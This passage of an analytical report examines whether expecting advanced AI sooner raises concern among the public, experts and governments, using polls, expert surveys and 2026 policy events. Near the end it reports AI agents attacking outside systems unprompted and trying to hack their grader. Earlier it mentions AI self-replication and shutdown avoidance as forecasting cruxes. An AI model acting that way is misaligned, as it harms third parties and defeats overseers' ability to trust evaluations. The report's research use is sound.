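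The two parties may have moved apart, however. In late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. Different pollsters asked the question, but that probably doesn't fully explain why the gap grew from 5 points to about 25. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18–21, found a gap of about the same size, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. If the warnings alarmed Democrats while Republicans became less worried, the national figure would hardly change.

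The headline of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that concern was rising in Britain, where people heard the same warnings.

### Whether people with short timelines worry more

National averages can't show whether the people who expect AI soonest worry most, because researchers have to ask the same people about both. The Sentience Institute found that Americans expect superintelligence within about five years, and says policymakers should therefore expect greater support for AI legislation in the near future. This assumes that people with shorter timelines are more likely to support legislation, which the institute didn't test.

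The AIMS data would allow such a test. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 answers to examine what predicts support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of AI, such as AGI smarter than humans. It measured perceived risk by how strongly people agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and might harm them, other Americans and future generations. It also measured trust in government, in AI companies and in the technology.

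| Predictor (one standard deviation higher) | Support for a slowdown | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The figures are in standard deviations and compare people who are alike on the other measures. Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. But Bullock and colleagues didn't include the date at which people expected advanced AI, even though the survey included a question about it. The data are public, so another researcher could add the date and fairly quickly check whether it predicts perceived risk, or support for regulation among people who perceive the same level of risk.

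Even a strong correlation could come from reverse causation, or from people who dislike AI agreeing with every negative statement about it. The link between perceived risk and policy support could have the same explanations. For example, a general dislike of AI could lead people to agree both that it will harm future generations and that governments should slow it down.

The Swedish survey provides some indirect evidence that timelines and attitudes are fairly separate, though it didn't measure worry. Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped people by which developments they expected. Better-educated people were considerably more likely to be in the optimistic group, which expected medical advances and few harms. But among those who thought a given development would happen, education wasn't significantly related to when they expected it. Older people expected uncontrollable superintelligence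 somewhat sooner (a correlation of −0.19), while people who said they knew more about AI expected it slightly later (0.14).

A better design would interview the same people twice and check whether those whose AI timelines had shortened became more worried than the others. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a panel survey, with 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. It gives separate results for each wave, broken down by party, age and use of AI, but doesn't show how individuals' answers changed.

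The center's question about the future isn't suited to this purpose either. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that in the first wave, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years and 42% a negative one. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects only more spam and fake videos could both answer "somewhat negative". If enough people took part in both waves, the center could find out who had become more pessimistic. To find out whether timelines played a part, a panel would have to ask people each time when they expect a milestone such as superintelligence.

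### Other reasons for concern to rise

Concern rose in 2023 and has risen since then among liberals and young adults. Shorter timelines are one possible explanation, but other changes happened over the same period, and some of them are better supported as explanations.

Distrust of the people in charge of AI is a strong candidate for explaining the rise in worry. In April 2025, 37% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the people and organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests, and by March 2026 that had risen to 47%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by almost the same amount over those eleven months. By September, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% had "not so much". Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that falling trust would increase support for a slowdown even if nobody changed their mind about when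 AI would arrive.

Politics explains the gap in concern between liberals and conservatives better than timelines do. Everyone saw the same technology improve, so if people were growing more worried because AI seemed closer, conservatives should have become more worried too. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity, and Bullock and colleagues found that political views made little difference to support for a slowdown or a ban. Clearer Thinking likewise found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI. By March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology in general causing the end of the human race, according to YouGov. President Trump has since opposed slowing AI development, which probably gave Republicans a reason to be less worried and Democrats a reason to be more worried. Liberals' timelines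 may have shortened while conservatives' didn't, but none of these polls measured timelines.

Using AI could make people either more or less worried. In June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly told YouGov that its effects on society would be positive, about twice the share among Americans as a whole. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that people who used AI more were less supportive of banning AI systems that have experiences of their own. But in an early YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Early users may have followed AI news closely and heard the arguments about extinction.

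Wider use of AI hasn't reassured Americans overall. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and expectations of harm also rose.

Incidents are the hardest explanation for rising worry to separate from timelines. When an AI agent causes damage, people learn that AI can already do something dangerous, which makes the danger seem both more real and closer. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, so its 73% could reflect fear of what AI had just done as much as fear of what was coming. Pollsters could separate the two by asking people, before and after an incident, when they expect AI to reach some further capability. If worry rose but the expected date stayed the same, the incident would have raised worry by making the danger believable.

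### Agreement and priority

Large majorities of Americans support regulating AI, whatever they expect of it. In the April 2026 YouGov poll, where people expected little improvement over the next decade, 75% wanted more regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow, heavily regulated development.

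Some of this agreement is shallow. In AIMS, 71% supported government regulation that slows down AI development, but 37% said they opposed it when responding to a separate question. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have agreed with both statements. Others may have agreed with the first because safety sounds sensible and agreeing required nothing of them.

Far fewer people call AI a top issue when they have to choose it over other problems. In AIMS, 72% agreed that AI safety is among the world's most important issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Those voters could name only two issues, whereas AIMS respondents could call any number important.

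The same poll found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought so but didn't put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% put AI in their top two. These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but expecting AI to cause extinction seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats it as a leading issue.

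Some of these voters may have called extinction likely without much conviction, just as people gave dates for sentient AI without being sure it was possible. Others may think extinction is likely only in some distant century, since the question as reported gave no time period. A shorter timeline could matter to this second group, because someone who expects extinction in 2300 has good reason to worry more about rent, but would have much less reason if they came to expect it in 2032.

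Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger from AI will seem theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. He points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but support a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. He cites abortion as a precedent, since polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If he is right, voters will give AI higher priority after it affects them or people they know, and a forecast won't have the same effect.

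Support for safety rules is already so high that believing AI is closer could raise it only a little. The priority people give AI has far more room to rise, so pollsters studying timelines would learn more by asking people to rank AI against other issues than by asking again whether they favor regulation.

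## Whether experts who expect AI sooner are more worried about it

For more than a decade, researchers have asked experts both when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, while pollsters have rarely asked the same members of the public both questions. If expecting AI sooner makes people more concerned, the experts who expect it earliest should be the most worried, unless something else in their views matters more.

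### When experts expect AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

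The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median arrival year of 2050. The 2050 date often appears without the 80%, as in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts. An expert who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and wouldn't put it at 50% until the late 2050s.

Panelists were also predicting when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives. A similar framing in an earlier LEAP survey led to a reporting error, which the Forecasting Research Institute corrected after readers complained (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*).

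Other forecasters give much earlier dates, often for different events. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on an opt-in online survey about AI progress in 2025. Lee lists two more forecasts, from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI as defined above, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
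| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median) |
| Online survey participants | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 (median) |
| Kokotajlo | AI can replace the human coders at an AI company | 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |

LEAP's forecasts may already be out of date. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey had closed. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies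 had been slightly too optimistic.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2022, 738 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences responded. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at a wider set of venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked about two kinds of automation and the long-run effects of advanced AI.

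| Median answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

In 2023, experts expected the automation of every occupation to come 69 years after machines could do every task better than people. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so it's hard to see why it would take that much longer. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of the sort of problem found in AI benchmarks, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and priests. Whatever the reason, any relationship between expected dates and worry could depend on which date researchers asked for.

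Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do the tasks moved 13 years earlier, but the median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome didn't change. This suggests that expecting AI sooner doesn't make researchers think it more dangerous, but the evidence is fairly weak. The two surveys had different participants, the question about outcomes had no deadline, and people who give small probabilities tend to choose round numbers like 5%.

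A second question was directly about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Kestin and Soares note that the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher numbers. The survey drew criticism, reflected in the Scientific American headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, though Grace and colleagues took steps to limit and check for such bias.

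Experts' predicted dates have not moved steadily earlier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found a median of 2040–2050 for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which is close to the 2023 result and earlier than the 2022 one.

### How dates and risk estimates go together

The most direct evidence comes from asking the same experts to estimate the risk under different rates of progress. In May and June 2026, LEAP panelists considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate, under each scenario, of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

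| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The two planners from the start expected AI in 5 and 35 years, and both gave its arrival a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Their estimates of the risk by 2100 would be about 10% and 7.7%, a ratio of only 1.3. The experts' ratio was 5, so they think rapid progress makes the danger greater as well as earlier. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

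The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes as well as when, so timing can't explain all of the difference in the experts' answers. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and someone who says that rapid progress would be five times as dangerous won't necessarily become five times as worried if it happens. Still, the answers are good evidence that experts think the speed of progress affects the risk.

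The people who expect AI soonest are not necessarily the most worried. LEAP's three groups gave the following answers across the two surveys. The first column shows each group's median forecast for the year by which AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. A major harm event means at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

| Group | Eight-hour tasks | Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | Expect AI to benefit the US over 20 years |
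|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 70% | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 62% | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 35% | 42.0% |

The groups that expected faster progress thought a major harm event more likely, but they were also more optimistic about AI overall. Both views are consistent with expecting AI to have large effects, good and bad. The superforecasters were the most concerned group if "concern" means expecting serious accidents, but probably the least concerned if it means expecting AI to make the country worse off. Three groups are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many ways besides their timelines.

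Half of the participants in the online survey expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. They may therefore have already expected AI soon and worried about it before they took the survey.

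### What separates worried researchers from the rest

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Two-thirds of the experts were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. These percentages match 86 people answering the question about their work, so only about eight were safety researchers, and averages for that group are unreliable.

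The experts rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

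The statement that AGI is too far away to worry about combines a view about when AGI will arrive with a judgment about whether to worry, so the expected split between the groups may not reflect timelines alone. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 but thinks preparation should start now would disagree with the statement, as would someone who expects AGI in 2030. Overall, 42% agreed with it, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% agreed with both.

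Safety researchers also differed from the rest on whether people could control AI. Field found that beliefs clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, people could switch it off, and others exaggerated the risks. They would therefore have little reason to worry about AGI even if it arrived next year. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

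Experts who knew less about safety research also tended to be less worried. Most of the experts (63%) had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some experts are skeptical because they don't know the arguments. That may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The relationships are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

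Field reports that timelines were strongly related to views on how serious the risk is. But these "timelines" are answers to the question of when we *should* build AGI. Unsurprisingly, people who fear AGI want it later, and their answers don't show when they expect it.

Support for slowing AI development now extends well beyond safety researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

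### Two months of argument between worried and skeptical forecasters

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out what causes this kind of disagreement by having the two sides work together. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, held video calls, explained each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk.

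At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.1%. Two months later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

| Forecast | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
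| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Differences over the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a typical pair, whose risk estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found these abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the worried person would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance that testers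 will find them, so the expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

or about 5% smaller than before. Other questions might close more of the gap together, but their answers would overlap, so their effects can't simply be added up. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often discuss as signs that AGI is close, were not strong cruxes.

Timelines over centuries mattered more. The two groups agreed that AI would outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, but their forecasts of when it would replace humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. One skeptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. The groups nearly agreed about the chance of severe harm over a thousand years. But that question also covered lesser disasters, such as a large fall in well-being, so the longer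 period can't explain all of the agreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to disagreements about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond, but they don't estimate each one's share. They think different views of how the world works underlie these disagreements. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more.

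In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one commenter doubts that this last difference reflects worldview, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory because the historical record supports the other side. Another replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records should count against this argument. That is a fair point about extinction, though the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters no more accurate overall than subject experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

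GPT-4 had come out just before the project, so advanced AI probably seemed closer than ever to many people. Still, six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates of how likely a catastrophe was, and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public were taking the risk more seriously. Visible progress can therefore reduce experts' concern if it also persuades them that society will respond.

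A low estimate didn't always mean a lack of concern, either. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Whether the worry could come first

Groups such as the online forecasters and Field's safety researchers tend to combine short timelines with high concern, but selection alone could explain this. People who think AI is both close and dangerous have the strongest reason to work in AI safety or fill in a long survey about AI progress. Comparing them with everyone else would then show a link between the two beliefs even if neither affected the other. Kestin and Soares give self-selection as one reason their Harvard audience put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. AI Impacts asked researchers about both timelines and extinction risk, so comparing individual answers within its sample would reduce this problem.

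People also learn beliefs from each other. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, one of the most informative questions for the worried group was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. If so, the median worried participant's risk estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence, not because they want to fit in. Either way, someone who joins a community where most people have short timelines and high risk estimates could adopt both at once.

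People's hopes could also influence when they expect AI. The "Maes–Garreau law", which the writer Kevin Kelly named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, holds that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit. A 70-year-old would expect AI within about 10 years and a 30-year-old within about 50. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of past predictions of human-level AI and found no sign that the dates followed the predictors' life expectancy. They did find that over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when people made them. AI Impacts' 2023 median for tasks and LEAP's 2026 median for AGI also fall in that range, at 24 years ahead, but AI Impacts' 2022 median was 38 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala's life expectancy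 finding is evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but they didn't test whether fear of AI makes people expect it sooner.

A third belief could also lead experts both to expect AGI sooner and to worry about AI. Suppose half of 200 experts believe current AI methods will keep improving until they produce very powerful systems, and half don't. Of those who believe this, 80% expect AGI within ten years and 80% are worried. Of those who don't, 20% expect it within ten years and 20% are worried. Suppose also that within each half, the date an expert expects has no effect on worry. Combining the two halves gives the following invented result.

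| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AGI within ten years | 68 | 32 |
| Expects AGI later | 32 | 68 |

Experts who expect AGI soon are more than twice as likely to be worried about AI as those who expect it later, but their timelines don't cause the worry. Persuading skeptical experts to expect AGI earlier, without changing their view of current methods, wouldn't make them more worried.

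Field's results suggest that something like this may happen in practice, since safety researchers were much more likely than the others to think that existing methods can produce AGI. If so, a demonstration of what AI can do might change both when people expect AGI and how risky they think it is, whereas a forecast would change only the expected date. The skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments, but the median skeptic said they would raise their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if AI were found to be able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

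## How timelines enter the decisions of governments, companies and funders

Governments and companies, like the skeptical forecasters, seem to respond more to demonstrations than to arguments. In most of the cases below, the people in charge acted after an incident or a striking new product, and their beliefs about timing mainly affected how they interpreted it.

### How a date reaches an institution

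Few officials work out an AI timeline for themselves. Fisher and Severini (2025) observe in *Making AI Inevitable* that policy leaders have often deferred to computer scientists, technology executives and think tanks. In May 2023, many prominent researchers signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety about the risk of extinction from AI, which contained no date. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited their warning when proposing steps towards global governance of AI. He treated it as the view of experts in general, though experts disagree even about whether AGI would transform society.

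Fisher and Severini trace much of that disagreement to assumptions about history and how technology develops. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". When an official asks a computer scientist for an AI timeline, the answer therefore reflects the scientist's view of history, and perhaps their mood, as well as their technical knowledge.

Elections should make politicians more sensitive to when AI is expected to arrive than the two planners at the start were. Under the same assumption of a constant yearly chance, AI has a 43% chance of arriving within a four-year term if the median is 5 years away, and an 8% chance if it is 35 years away. A president who cared only about that term would see more than five times the risk under the short timeline, even though the total risk is the same. That president would also gain little from preparation whose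 benefits came under a successor.

Lawmaking is also slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in 2024. If the median estimate for AI's arrival is five years away, there is about a one-in-three chance that it arrives during three years of negotiation, so an official with a short timeline has reason to prefer measures that need no new law. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worried that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

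Companies can commit to act when a model reaches a certain capability, which avoids having to predict the date. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work whenever a model fails. Other developers would then pause related work until they all had adequate precautions in place. The companies would have to agree on the tests, but not on when a model will fail them.

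Public pressure doesn't depend on a predicted date either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans say it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI. But about four in ten trust neither party on the issue, so worried voters have no obvious party to reward. Campaigners also lobby politicians directly. Fortune (2026) reports that the group ControlAI is active in several countries, including the United States, where members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the summer of 2026.

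### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
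| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The rise in support for regulation is much larger than chance would produce, and ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences. It isn't clear that timelines contributed. Most of the questions were about what AI would do between 2025 and 2050, and an official could become more pessimistic about that period without expecting any particular capability sooner.

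Hatz and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect more jumps in support as AI advances. But the American public's concern also jumped in 2023 and then stayed level through three years of rapid AI progress, so a second jump among officials is far from certain.

Officials can also support regulation in a survey without committing to act on it. In the same study, 57% thought they probably wouldn't have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, and 14 became law.

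### When progress seemed to slow in 2025

Officials can also respond to signs that AGI is further away. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many commentators found it disappointing. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the "doomer" accounts of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were performing at similar levels, with none racing ahead.

The belief that AI progress has slowed doesn't seem to have changed American policy much. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5's disappointing release. Slower progress gave the administration another argument for a policy it had already chosen. This kind of reverse causation, in which a policy leads officials to favor a particular timeline, makes their public statements about timelines a poor guide to why they act.

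Britain was also slow to regulate over the same period. In January 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" on its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Governments delay bills for many reasons, so the delay isn't evidence that ministers thought powerful AI was far off.

### The British prime minister's tipping point

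By November 2026, Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, though he gave no year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls such self-improvement a "dangerous tipping point" and says that AI is advancing much faster than anyone expected.

Burnham's belief came largely from expert advice. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and had a letter from the directors of the government's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes parts of the letter, in which they warned that there were "no known methods" for ensuring a model always acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable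 systems. They also described how much AI research was already being done by AI. OpenAI, for instance, valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. These passages concern the present state of AI and safety methods, and someone who expected superintelligence in 2050 could accept all of them.

The previous week, attackers had hit Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI.

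Burnham ordered an investigation into the attack and a review of every department's cyber defenses. Both measures respond to the attack and would have made sense without any talk of self-improving AI. The £500 million mentioned in the announcement for testing AI models and for cyber defense was already in the Budget. The tipping point seems to have mattered most for Burnham's decision to set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and his promise to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an agreement to keep humans in control of AI.

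Neither measure restricts what a company may build. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. If the tipping point is as near as he suggested, it could easily arrive before countries agree on those principles.

### Trump from "hoax" to guardrails

On September 14, 2026, President Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). He blamed efforts to limit the technology on a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was himself a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

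Two weeks later Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord there, which Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court will enforce it.

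In early November, Reuters reported Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His position had undergone a real but fairly small change, from denying the danger to accepting some voluntary precautions.

None of these remarks includes a date. On the day of the accord, Trump also said that AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". He evidently expects AI to be enormously important, yet he called the danger a hoax, so persuading him that powerful AI is closer might only make him keener to have it first.

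Events that month better explain the change. AI systems had just had their most alarming run of safety failures, the heads of the companies were asking for a slowdown, and midterm elections were approaching. These pressures came at once, so it's hard to say which mattered most.

### The September 2026 warnings

A researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September with a warning about AI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Later that week, Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

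In January, Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers, which Kahn (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. He already thought human-level AI could be as little as one or two years away, but argued that stopping or even substantially slowing its development was untenable. Eight months later he wanted a slowdown, so his short timeline can't have been enough on its own to make him want one.

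Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Nobody had asked them to, and the targets had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them.

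The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more skilled group of agents with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His fear depended on both the incident and his forecast of AI progress. The incident gave more reason to think that future agents would have bad aims, but someone who expected AI to stay at its 2026 level could have treated it as a lesson learned with little harm.

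Amodei also says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. On this view, the best time to slow down is shortly before AI becomes dangerous, so knowing the date is more valuable, but an error is also more harmful.

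He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

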